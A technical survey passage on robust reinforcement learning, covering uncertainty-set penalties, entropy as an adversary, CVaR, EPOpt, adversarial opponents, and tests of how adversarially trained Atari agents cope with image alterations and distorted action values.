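Derman and colleagues also show that an agent can follow the gradient of the worst case over a ball-shaped uncertainty set using only transitions from the estimated model. Some earlier methods sampled from every model in their uncertainty set, which works only if that set is finite.

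### Uncertain dynamics

Now let the transition probabilities out of state $s$ also differ from their estimates, by a table of numbers whose overall length is at most $\alpha_P$. The same argument gives a second penalty:

$$\alpha_r\,\|\pi(\cdot|s)\| + \gamma\,\alpha_P\,\|V\|\,\|\pi(\cdot|s)\|$$

Here $\alpha_r$ is the radius for rewards and $V$ is the vector of state values. The penalty has to involve the value function because sending the agent to a different state is harmful only if that state has a lower value.

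The published formula doesn't fully reflect this. In a task with four states that are each worth 10, no change in the dynamics can affect the return, yet $\|V\|$ is 20 and the penalty is positive, because the ball also contains changes after which the probabilities no longer add up to 1. If every change must sum to zero and the radius is too small to make any probability negative, $\|V - \bar{V}\|$ replaces $\|V\|$, where $\bar{V}$ is the mean of $V$ over the states. This norm is 0 for four values of 10. For values of 0, 10, 10 and 20, it is 14.1, compared with 24.5 for $\|V\|$.

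The guarantees of Derman and colleagues hold only for a small $\alpha_P$. Updates are guaranteed to converge only if $\alpha_P$ is below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{S})$, where $S$ is the number of states. For 25 states and $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is about 0.002. Their proof that the resulting policy is optimal has a further condition, whose meaning they describe as unclear. It amounts to requiring that $\alpha_P$ be no larger than the smallest transition probability out of the state. In most grid worlds that probability is zero, because the agent can reach only neighbouring cells, so the proof applies there only when $\alpha_P$ is zero and the dynamics are not uncertain.

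The formula saves a great deal of computation. On a five-by-five grid with a known model, evaluating a policy took 54.8 seconds by solving a minimisation problem at each update and 0.02 seconds with the penalty, and both methods gave the same values. Finding a good policy took 119 seconds with the minimisation and 0.03 seconds with the penalty. The test used no neural network, so it doesn't show how well the penalty works when a deep agent has to estimate $V$, let alone its length over all states.

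### Entropy as an adversary over rewards

An entropy bonus also corresponds to a worst case over rewards. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) derive the set involved. With $A$ actions, the entropy of a policy is $\ln A$ minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy $u$. Adding $\tau$ times the entropy therefore leads to the same policy as subtracting $\tau$ times the divergence, where $\tau$ is the temperature. For a single decision,

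$$\sum_a \pi(a)r(a) - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,u) = \min_{\Delta} \sum_a \pi(a)\big[r(a) - \Delta(a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{A}\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\tau} \le 1$$

Here $\Delta(a)$ is the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for action $a$. At the minimum, $e^{\Delta(a)/\tau}$ is proportional to $\pi(a)$, and the constraint fixes the scale:

$$\Delta(a) = \tau \ln \pi(a) + \tau \ln A$$

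The adversary lowers the reward for actions that the agent takes more often than a uniform policy would, and raises it for the others.

With two actions whose rewards are 1 and 0, and a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the best regularised policy chooses them with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, which are proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$. The adversary lowers the first reward by 0.380 and raises the second by 0.620, so both actions are worth 0.620. The agent therefore cannot gain by changing its probabilities, as in any equilibrium of a two-player game.

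| Policy | Ordinary reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better action | 1.000 | 0.307 |
| Probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.620 |
| Coin toss | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The constant $\tau \ln A$, here 0.693, doesn't affect which policy is best, but without it both actions would be worth 1.313, and the "worst case" would be better than the original rewards. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) includes the constant in its formula for the worst-case return but omits it from the worst-case reward for policy entropy in a summary table. Brekelmans and colleagues trace two odd conclusions in earlier work to the same omission. One is that entropy protects only against increases in reward, and the other is that a stronger bonus can make a policy less robust.

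The set is also narrow. Its constraint implies that the average of $\Delta$ over the actions is never positive, so the adversary can move reward from some actions to others but can't lower all rewards at once. It also can't lower any single reward by more than $\tau \ln A$. With two actions and the CoinRun experiments' baseline coefficient of 0.01, that limit is 0.007. An entropy bonus of the usual size therefore guarantees very little robustness, at least when rewards are around 1.

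In longer tasks, the same reasoning applies in every state, with Q-values in place of rewards. Under the optimal regularised policy, the adversary lowers the reward for each action by its advantage. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this in a grid world with a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping into water. When the agent is beside the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) extends the equivalence to other policy regularisers.

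*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of rewards a designer cares about, there is some reward function whose entropy-regularised policy is also the best worst-case policy for that set. But the proof builds that reward function from the best worst-case policy, so the designer would have to solve the original problem first.

### Does entropy protect against changed dynamics?

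For dynamics, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves a lower bound on the worst-case return rather than an equality. The bound requires the agent to train on a pessimistic reward, which contains the logarithm of the original reward and a term for the randomness of the dynamics. The original reward must be positive, and the randomness term is hard to estimate unless every state has equally random dynamics.

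Their experiments support the more modest claim that agents that have learned several ways to do a task often still succeed when a change blocks one of them. In a simulated peg-insertion task, an agent trained without the entropy bonus always took the same route to the hole, while an agent trained with it took many. The researchers then searched for the most harmful shift of the hole. Both agents coped with small shifts, only the agent trained with the bonus coped with shifts of 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger ones. In a task where a robot pushes a puck, they moved the puck partway through the episode, and only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient coped with larger displacements.

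A further test, with adversarial rewards on four simulated robots, gives weaker evidence. The adversary replaced the reward with $r(s,a) - \ln \pi(a|s)$, whose expected value is the ordinary reward plus the policy's entropy. The entropy-regularised agent trains to maximise this same quantity, so its win is unsurprising.

### Entropy over actions and entropy over states

Randomising actions tends to scatter an agent around a single route, which doesn't help much if something blocks the whole route. Ashlag and colleagues study a bonus for the entropy of the distribution $d$ of states the agent visits, which rewards the agent for spreading its visits over many states, and so for using several routes.

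This bonus also equals a worst case over rewards. If $S$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is now the adversary's budget, the worst-case return is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \alpha\big(\ln S - H(d)\big) - \epsilon$$

With policy entropy, the change in a state's rewards depends only on the agent's action probabilities in that state. The adversary for state entropy instead reduces rewards most in the states the agent visits most often. Ashlag and colleagues describe state entropy as protecting against global rather than local changes.

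The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how much the adversary can concentrate its reward reductions in a few states. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the adversary can lower the average reward in each state by at most $\epsilon$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, only the mean reduction over all states must be at most $\epsilon$. In that limit, with two states and a budget of 0.5, the adversary could lower the average reward by 1 in one state and leave the other unchanged.

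For dynamics, Ashlag and colleagues again prove only a lower bound. If rewards are positive and $d$ sums to 1, then for every change in the dynamics within a certain set,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{changed}}[r] \ge \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}[\ln r] + \alpha\big(H(d) - \ln S\big) - \epsilon\Big)$$

The set limits how far the changed dynamics can shift the agent's visits. Suppose that two states have rewards of 1 and 0.5, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and that every shift within the limit is possible.

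| Share of visits to the two states | Ordinary mean reward | Guaranteed by the bound | Lowest in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The bound holds for both policies but ranks them in the wrong order, so maximising it can favour a policy that is worse both on average and in the worst case. The bound also becomes looser if the designer adds policy entropy with the same coefficient. Ashlag and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight, though, so this isn't evidence that policy entropy does harm.

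A penalty that depends only on the policy and the estimated dynamics, as both kinds of entropy do, cannot exactly equal a worst case over dynamics. If every reward is the same constant, changing the dynamics doesn't affect the return, so the penalty must be zero. Since the penalty doesn't depend on the rewards, it must then be zero for all other rewards too. A penalty that reproduces a worst case over dynamics therefore has to depend on the rewards, as the one by Derman and colleagues does through $V$.

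### Obstacles and rollouts

Ashlag and colleagues tested both kinds of entropy on agents that had trained without obstacles. For each kind, they chose the largest coefficient that lowered the nominal return by less than 5% and trained 25 agents with different random seeds. The agents with state entropy also had a policy entropy bonus, because training was unstable without it.

The agent had to cross an eight-by-eight grid from one corner to the opposite one. When the researchers added a long wall at a random position, agents with state entropy succeeded much more often than those with policy entropy alone or no regularisation. When they scattered seven small blocks instead, both kinds of entropy helped, policy entropy slightly more. When they moved the goal, both helped again, but state entropy helped more. State entropy also did better in a simulated pushing task with a barrier between the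 puck and its target.

These results fit the distinction between local and global changes. To check whether the policy entropy bonus was responsible for the robustness, the researchers continued training an agent in the pushing task for two million steps with state entropy alone. The agent remained about as robust, although its actions became much less random. However, the state entropy in this task covered only the puck's position, which is what the barrier restricts. A designer who doesn't know what will change might choose less useful features.

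State entropy also needs more data than policy entropy. The algorithm estimates state entropy from rollouts (complete episodes under the current policy) by measuring each visited state's distance to its nearest neighbours. With only four rollouts per estimate, its advantage over policy entropy in the pushing task was no longer clear. The nominal return hardly changed, so a designer wouldn't notice the problem without testing with obstacles.

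Ashlag and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that, in a space with $D$ dimensions, the error of the estimate shrinks with the number of rollouts $n$ as $n^{-1/D}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the return. In eight dimensions, halving the error therefore takes 256 times as many rollouts, compared with four times as many for the return. The second is that the agent can raise an estimate based on a single rollout by following one long, winding route that visits many states. The agent then becomes more deterministic, and a single obstacle can stop it. The second cause is probably more important here, because the puck's position has only two dimensions, for which the two rates are the same.

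### Conditional value at risk

Between the mean and the minimum lies conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction $q$ of outcomes. For a random return $R$,

$$\text{CVaR}_q(R) = \max_w \left\{ w - \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, w - R)\big] \right\}$$

It equals the mean when $q = 1$ and approaches the lowest possible return as $q$ approaches zero. Policy A from the opening example earns 100 in three of four equally likely conditions and 0 in the fourth, while policy B earns 60 in all four.

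| Worst fraction of conditions | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 |
| 62.5% | 60 | 60 |
| 100% | 75 | 60 |

CVaR is a worst case over probabilities. It equals the lowest mean that an adversary can produce by reweighting the outcomes, if it can multiply each outcome's probability by at most $1/q$. When $q = 50\%$, the adversary can double the probability of condition 4 from 25% to 50%, which lowers A's mean to 50. When $q = 62.5\%$, it can raise that probability to 40%, which makes the two policies' means equal.

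*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this reading to whole episodes. The CVaR of the total return equals the worst expected return when an adversary can multiply the transition probabilities at every step, as long as the product of its multipliers along any path is at most $1/q$. This limit applies to the whole episode, whereas a rectangular set has a separate limit for each step. For example, if a robot has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, the probability of three slips in a row is one in a million. An adversary that can double the chance at every step raises this to eight in a million, but one with a total limit of 2 can raise it only to two in a million.

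The shared budget makes CVaR less pessimistic but harder to optimise, because the best action depends on how much of the budget remains. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the usual Bellman optimality equations fail. Chow and colleagues added the current risk level to the state and proposed a Bellman equation for the enlarged problem, which they intended to give the best policy for every starting risk level at once.

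That equation is wrong for choosing actions. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example in which it estimates a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR is 0, and shows that the loss has no upper limit. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) constructs a task in which the best policies for three starting risk levels reach the same state at risk level 0.5 but each need a different action there. No single policy of the proposed form can therefore be optimal for all three. CVaR can still be read as a worst case when the policy is fixed.

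Entropy bonuses can make CVaR much worse. Suppose one action earns 10 for certain, and another earns −1,000 with probability 10% and 122.1 otherwise, for a mean of 9.89. Without a bonus, an agent that maximises the mean takes the safe action, and its CVaR, the mean of its worst tenth of outcomes, is 10. With a temperature of 1, it takes the risky action 47% of the time, and its CVaR falls to about −467. Ashlag and colleagues prove that such a loss can be arbitrarily large at any temperature. An entropy bonus protects an agent against changes in which action is better, but it also leads the agent to try risky actions whose mean reward is almost as high.

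### EPOpt

Deep agents can avoid the difficulties with Bellman equations by selecting low-return episodes directly. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains a policy on a collection of simulators with different physical properties. In each round, the algorithm runs one episode in each of many randomly drawn simulators, then updates the policy with TRPO using only the fraction $q$ of episodes with the lowest returns. With 100 episodes and $q = 0.1$, it learns from the ten worst.

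The paper's objective is the mean return over the hardest simulators, but its algorithm ranks single episodes, so the update may include an unlucky episode from an easy simulator and omit a lucky one from a hard simulator. The method therefore protects partly against bad luck and partly against hard simulators.

Starting with a small $q$ made training unstable. An agent that learns only from its failures gets few examples of what works, so Rajeswaran and colleagues train on all episodes at first and lower $q$ later.

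EPOpt was tested on a simulated hopping robot whose torso mass varied. Agents trained with TRPO at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when the mass was even slightly different. An EPOpt agent with $q = 0.1$, trained on masses with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, did well at every mass tested. It performed almost as well as an agent trained for one particular mass did at that mass.

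This comparison changes two things, because the EPOpt agent both trained on varied masses and concentrated on the worst episodes. Training on varied masses alone might have been enough. The lack of a drawback may also be specific to this task, where a single way of hopping seems to work at every mass.

### Training against a disturbing opponent

If the minimum has no formula and random sampling rarely finds bad conditions, a second agent can learn to create them. Pinto and colleagues introduced this approach in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), or RARL. The agent chooses actions $a_t$ and the opponent chooses disturbances $b_t$, such as forces on a robot's body, in a zero-sum game:

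$$\max_\pi \min_\nu\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, b_t)\Big]$$

*Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the opponent's task as finding hard examples, the paths through the state space that lead to the worst rewards.

If the opponent can apply its full force at every step, whatever it did before, the disturbances form a rectangular set, which makes the solution pessimistic. Unlike the penalties, an opponent also has to be trained at a suitable pace, because it gives little protection if it learns too slowly and may stop the agent from ever succeeding if it learns too fast.

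*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found signs of the second problem in a driving task. The RARL variants and another method that solved a zero-sum game performed poorly on both safety and efficiency, probably because the opponent became too strong for the agent to recover. The most robust version also gave the opponent a cooperative reward and trained each side against an average of the other's past policies. It drove more cautiously than an agent trained without an opponent, but was safer and more consistent between tests.

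Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, also blame the zero-sum game for overly cautious agents and unstable training. In their version, the agent accounts for the opponent's likely response when it updates its policy, and the opponent's goal is no longer the exact opposite of the agent's. This produces conditions that are difficult but solvable. They report more stable training and better robustness in robot control and highway merging.

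For disturbances to the agent's own actions, training doesn't need an opponent. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, learn a second Q-function whose target contains the worst allowed disturbance:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a' + \delta)$$

WocaR-RL uses a similar target for false observations. Nie and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the policy's true value under the strongest such disturbance, but only if the minimum is computed exactly. In practice, a gradient search may miss the worst $\delta$ and so overestimate the value.

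The policy then trains on a weighted mixture of the ordinary and worst-case values. If the two gradients conflict, the TD3 version removes the part of each that opposes the other. A designer can adjust the weight to move between average-case and worst-case training without changing the set of disturbances.

### Choosing the set

All of these methods optimise for the worst case over a set that the designer chooses, sometimes unknowingly. Setting an entropy coefficient, for example, also limits how far each reward may fall, and the coefficient that gives the best exploration need not correspond to any plausible error in the rewards. A norm ball or a limit on forces makes the set explicit, but a set large enough to include one realistic error usually includes many unrealistic ones, and the worst case may be one of those.

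Data from the real task can help narrow the choice. Rajeswaran and colleagues run the EPOpt policy in the target environment, then raise the probabilities of the simulators that best explain what happened. If two simulators start out equally likely, and the observed episode has a probability of 0.02 under one and 0.005 under the other, their new probabilities are 80% and 20%. The agent then trains again on the updated collection. The update can only reweight conditions that the simulator can represent, although Rajeswaran and colleagues report that their policies were also robust to some effects missing from the collection.

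## What worst-case training costs under ordinary changes

The usual uncertainty set for Atari agents lets an adversary change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. A slightly tilted camera or a brighter screen changes the image far more than that, so a guarantee for the set does not cover such changes. Korkmaz argues that robust training makes agents cope with them worse than vanilla training does. The evidence comes from tests on altered images and from studies of how robust training affects the Q-function.

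### Six small changes to the picture

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered the screen in six ways while trained agents played Atari games. Each alteration stayed the same for the whole game and required no access to the agent's network.

| Alteration | Settings in the five games |
|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast: multiply each pixel by $\alpha$ and add $\beta$ | $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 2.4, $\beta$ from −275 to 40 |
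| Median blur: replace each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood | 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels |
| Rotation about the centre | 1.4 to 5 degrees |
| Shift | up to 2 pixels along each axis |
| Perspective: move the corners of the image | at most 1 to 3 pixels |
| Compression artifacts | loss of fine detail, as in a JPEG file |

The impact of an alteration is the share of the agent's score that it destroys:

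$$I = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{score}_{\min}}$$

Here $\text{score}_{\min}$ is the lowest possible score in the game. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so a fall from 21 to 0 is an impact of 0.5.

The first tests used vanilla agents trained with double DQN, a deep version of Double Q-learning. For comparison, Korkmaz also attacked these agents with a method by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's preferred action. The alterations had a greater impact than the attack in 24 of 30 combinations of game and alteration. In 27 of the 30, they also stayed closer to the original picture in perceptual distance, which approximates human judgement of similarity by comparing an image-recognition network's responses to two pictures. In JamesBond, for example, the attack had an impact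 of 0.45 at a distance of 0.262, while changing the brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.91 at a distance of 0.011.

These results show that vanilla agents are fragile in many more ways than the literature on attacks suggests, but not that ordinary changes are worse than the worst case. The Carlini–Wagner attack isn't the worst case because, unlike PA-AD, it changes the agent's action without looking for the most harmful one or planning ahead.

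Some of the alterations also remove information that any player would need. In Riverraid, $\alpha$ was 2.4 and $\beta$ was −275, so if out-of-range values are clipped, every pixel darker than level 115 turns black. A 3 by 3 median filter erases an isolated 2 by 2 dot, because the dot never fills more than four of the window's nine pixels. The perceptual measure averages over the whole picture, so it may barely change when a small object that the game depends on disappears.

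### Robust agents on the same pictures

Korkmaz then compared vanilla agents with two kinds of robust agent, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, in BankHeist and Pong, again over ten runs. SA-DDQN adds the SA hinge penalty to double DQN. The table shows the impact of each alteration at the settings used in the vanilla tests, so lower numbers are better.

| Alteration | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Vanilla | Pong: SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Vanilla |
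|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Median blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

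Nearly every agent loses almost all of its score, so the table gives little evidence about which training method is better. The only large difference favours robust training. On blurred BankHeist images, SA-DDQN kept almost all of its score, while the vanilla agent lost 98%. The average impact over the six alterations in both games is 0.89 for SA-DDQN and 0.99 for both RADIAL and vanilla training. Without the blurred images, all three averages lie between 0.98 and 1.00.

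None of these agents had trained on altered images either. DrQ, the augmentation method from Kostrikov and colleagues, trains on random shifts of up to four pixels, which include the one- or two-pixel shifts that made all three agents collapse. The collapse may therefore reflect a lack of augmentation more than any effect of adversarial training.

Tests in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the alterations are much better evidence against robust training than the table is, because they use changes mild enough to show a difference between the agents. Over a wide range of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression settings, vanilla agents lost less performance than robustly trained ones. The clearest result came from raising the brightness of the whole picture. Shifts between 3.1 and 20 levels had an impact close to 1 on the robustly trained agent and a negligible one on the vanilla agent.

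A shift of 3.1 levels is about three times the usual training radius. When an optimiser picks the perturbation, vanilla agents do far worse than robust ones even at the training radius. In BankHeist, Li and colleagues' vanilla agent lost almost its whole score to changes of one level. A vanilla agent can therefore tolerate 20 levels of uniform brightening and still fail when an optimiser chooses a pattern of one-level changes, so performance under one kind of change doesn't predict performance under the other.

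The brightness result may also depend on how the robust agent trained. An attack radius of 5/255 allows many perturbations, including a uniform shift of 3.1 levels. Under an attack of that radius in BankHeist, Li and colleagues' SA-DQN agent kept most of its score if it had trained with convex relaxation, and almost none if it had trained with gradient search. If brightening by 3.1 levels made the convex agent collapse in that game, the attack must have missed a perturbation much more harmful than the ones it found. Repeating the brightness test on both versions would show whether the lost score comes from the SA penalty itself or from one way of computing it.

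It is also unclear whether the ten runs are ten games by a single trained agent, as the ten episodes in some of Korkmaz's related studies appear to be. If so, they don't show how much the result would vary if the agents were retrained.

### Coarse and fine patterns

The proposed explanation for the brightness result involves spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of waves, with low frequencies for broad patterns and high frequencies for fine ones. Brightening every pixel by the same amount changes only the component at frequency zero, which is the mean brightness. Adding a checkerboard that raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by one level does not change the mean and affects only the highest frequencies.

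Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find small perturbations that change an agent's action, then computed their energy at each frequency $f$:

$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \sum_{\max(u,v) = f} |F(u,v)|^2$$

Here $F(u,v)$ is the strength of the wave with horizontal and vertical frequencies $u$ and $v$. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations that worked on SA-DDQN agents had more of their energy at low frequencies than those that worked on vanilla agents. On this account, robust training removes an agent's sensitivity to fine patterns and leaves it more sensitive to coarse ones, such as brightness.

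The uncertainty set allows uniform shifts of one level as well as fine patterns such as checkerboards, but vanilla agents are weakest against the fine patterns. A search for the worst perturbation will therefore mostly find those, and training will mostly reduce the network's sensitivity to them. A network that relies less on fine detail has to rely more on broad areas of light and dark, which a change in brightness affects directly.

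The account also fits the results for blur, since blurring removes fine detail and an agent that has learned to ignore fine detail should lose little. But compression also removes fine detail, and it had an impact of 0.96 on SA-DDQN in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong. The blocky edges that compression adds may explain this. RADIAL did as badly as vanilla training on blurred BankHeist images, so not every robust method produces tolerance of blur. The evidence is a correlation across a few games. A direct test would train agents against perturbations from one frequency band at a time and check whether their weaknesses change as predicted.

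All the perturbations in the 2021 frequency study changed each pixel by less than 1/255, the radius at which SA-DDQN had trained, and Korkmaz concludes that the attack overcomes the certified defence. A valid certificate rules out successful attacks within that radius for the states it covers. Zhang and colleagues could certify every action of their convex agent in Freeway, but fewer than half in RoadRunner. The attacks must therefore have succeeded in uncertified states, or against agents trained differently from the certified ones.

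### Values of the actions not taken

An agent that takes the highest-valued action only needs to rank the best action first. The order of the other actions matters when the top action is unavailable, for instance because a joint has failed or a safety rule forbids the movement. It also matters when a designer trains the agent further, since a wrong order leads the agent to explore poor alternatives.

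Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, tested this ranking by making agents take their second-ranked action in a growing share of states. Vanilla agents lost less of their score than SA-DDQN agents. In BankHeist, the vanilla agent never lost more than 55% of its score, even when it took the second-ranked action in a large share of states.

*How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) extends the test to the lowest-ranked action and reports more detailed results. In each episode, the agent takes the action being tested in a fraction $\Omega$ of states, chosen at random, and its highest-ranked action in the rest. The table gives the area under the curve of performance drop against $\Omega$, which is the average drop over all fractions from 0 to 1.

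| Game and forced action | Robust training | Vanilla training |
|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, second-ranked | 0.449 | 0.191 |
| BankHeist, lowest-ranked | 0.311 | 0.398 |
| RoadRunner, second-ranked | 0.414 | 0.247 |
| RoadRunner, lowest-ranked | 0.345 | 0.393 |
| Freeway, second-ranked | 0.351 | 0.302 |
| Freeway, lowest-ranked | 0.241 | 0.311 |

In all three games, the robust agent lost less by taking the action it ranked last than by taking the one it ranked second. Vanilla agents lost more with the last-ranked action, consistent with their ranking, though in Freeway the two drops differ by less than one standard error. The robust agent's reversed order is stronger evidence of a wrong ranking than a large drop from the second-ranked action, which might only mean that the agent reaches states where every alternative is poor.

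The SA hinge could cause this by lowering the value of whichever action ranks closest to the agent's preferred one. In many games, that action does almost the same thing as the preferred one. In RoadRunner, for example, "left" and "left and fire" both move the player left. If the agent prefers one, the other should come second with nearly the same value, but the hinge penalises a gap smaller than a set margin. It can therefore push a good substitute below much worse actions. Freeway has only three actions, none of them near-duplicates, and it shows the smallest difference between robust and vanilla agents.

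This can't be the whole explanation. RADIAL's loss gives little weight to pairs of actions with nearly equal values, yet Korkmaz, in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, reports a similar pattern for RADIAL in RoadRunner. The main paper also reports it for CAR-DQN, which it calls Optimal Robust Policy, although CAR-DQN's loss contains no margin between actions.

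The robust agents also assigned higher values to their top-ranked actions than vanilla agents did while earning similar scores, which suggests overestimation. Korkmaz supports both findings with a theorem about a task in which the three actions are worth 1, $\delta$ and $\eta$, with $\delta$ slightly above $\eta$. With $\delta = 0.20$, $\eta = 0.19$ and a perturbation radius of 0.1, raising the weights behind the first and third values by 4% and lowering those behind the second by 4% gives estimates of 1.04, 0.192 and 0.198. The best action is now overestimated and the other two are in the wrong order. The best action's lead at the worst nearby observation has grown from 0.66 to 0.70, so a penalty that always falls as the lead grows is lower for the wrong values than for the right ones.

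The theorem leaves out the safety margin $c$, beyond which the published SA penalty is flat. If $c$ is below 0.66, both sets of values receive the same penalty, so the Bellman error favours the correct ones. The theorem therefore proves less about SA-DDQN than the experiments suggest.

A second theorem in the same paper concerns actions with nearly equal values. Two actions are worth 0.01 and 0 in state $s_1$, and 0.8 and 1 in state $s_2$, which is a distance of 1 away. A linear Q-function that is exact in both states switches its preferred action at a distance of 0.048 from $s_1$, so it isn't robust at a radius of 0.1. Values of 0.8 and 0.7 in $s_1$ would make it robust, but they are far too high. Li and colleagues defend the claim that robust and ordinary training aim at the same Q-function under their consistency assumption, and this example shows that the claim doesn't hold in general.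 However, a wrong choice in $s_1$ loses only 0.01 in value, so the protection gained by overestimating here is hardly worth having.

### What robust agents are still sensitive to

If robust training removed an agent's weaknesses, perturbations that fool vanilla agents should have no effect on it. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested this by computing a perturbation from one random frame of a vanilla agent's game and adding it, unchanged, to every frame that a different agent saw. Random noise of the same length as the perturbation did almost no harm.

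| Robust agent's game | Random noise | Perturbation from the same game | Perturbation from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

The numbers are again impacts, but the minimum is now the score of an agent that always takes the worst action. For RoadRunner and Pong, the perturbation in the last column came from a vanilla agent playing CrazyClimber. It cut the robust agents' scores by 54.6% and 65.9% respectively, although those agents had trained on a different game with a different algorithm.

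If the value of each action $a$ is linear in the state, $w_a^\top s$, a single perturbation can work in every state. Moving the observation along $w_b$ raises the value of action $b$ by the same amount everywhere, so the agent takes $b$ too often. Vanilla agents behaved somewhat like this. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the actions that changed became the same action, and the agent got stuck. In JamesBond, one fixed perturbation had an impact of 0.61, while perturbations computed separately for each frame had an impact of only 0.10, because they pushed the agent towards a different action each time.

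The transfer results show that robust agents still have serious weaknesses, but not that they have more than vanilla agents. When Korkmaz added perturbations from other games to vanilla agents' frames, the more consistent of two attack methods had impacts of 0.82 in RoadRunner, 0.95 in Pong and 0.50 in BankHeist. These are all higher than the corresponding impacts on robust agents, although the perturbations may have come from different games or a different method. The results also don't contradict the certificates, because the tests limited only the overall length of the perturbation, so single pixels could change by more than 1/255.

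In the 2021 frequency study, Korkmaz also mapped which pixels matter by setting one pixel at a time to zero and recording how much value the agent would lose by acting on the altered image. The ratio $\|K\|_1/\|K\|_2$ measures how widely the losses in the resulting map $K$ are spread. If $n$ pixels matter equally and the rest not at all, the ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, so its square gives an effective number of pixels that matter.

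| Game | Ratio, vanilla | Ratio, SA-DDQN | Effective pixels, vanilla | Effective pixels, SA-DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2.0 | 2,480 | 4 |

The robust agents' sensitivity was much more concentrated than the vanilla agents', and not always in sensible places. In Freeway it formed a regular grid, whereas the vanilla agent was sensitive to the area where it was moving. But in RoadRunner, vanilla agents were sensitive to a part of the screen that the player can't reach. The ratio ignores the size of the losses, so an agent with a few serious weaknesses can score the same as one with a few trivial ones.

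Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the direction to which an agent is most sensitive over many states. For each state $s_i$, let $g_i$ be the gradient that shows which change in the observation most quickly reduces the probability of the agent's favourite action. The principal direction is the vector of length 1 that lines up best with all these gradients:

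$$\mathcal{G} = \arg\max_{\|z\|=1} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z^\top g_i)^2$$

If three states have gradients of (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), the principal direction is (1, 0), and the mean squared gradient along it is 8/3. Along (0, 1), the mean is 1/3. The ratio of the second mean to the first, 0.125, measures how well (0, 1) would substitute for the principal direction. The study uses such ratios to compare an agent's sensitivity under different conditions.

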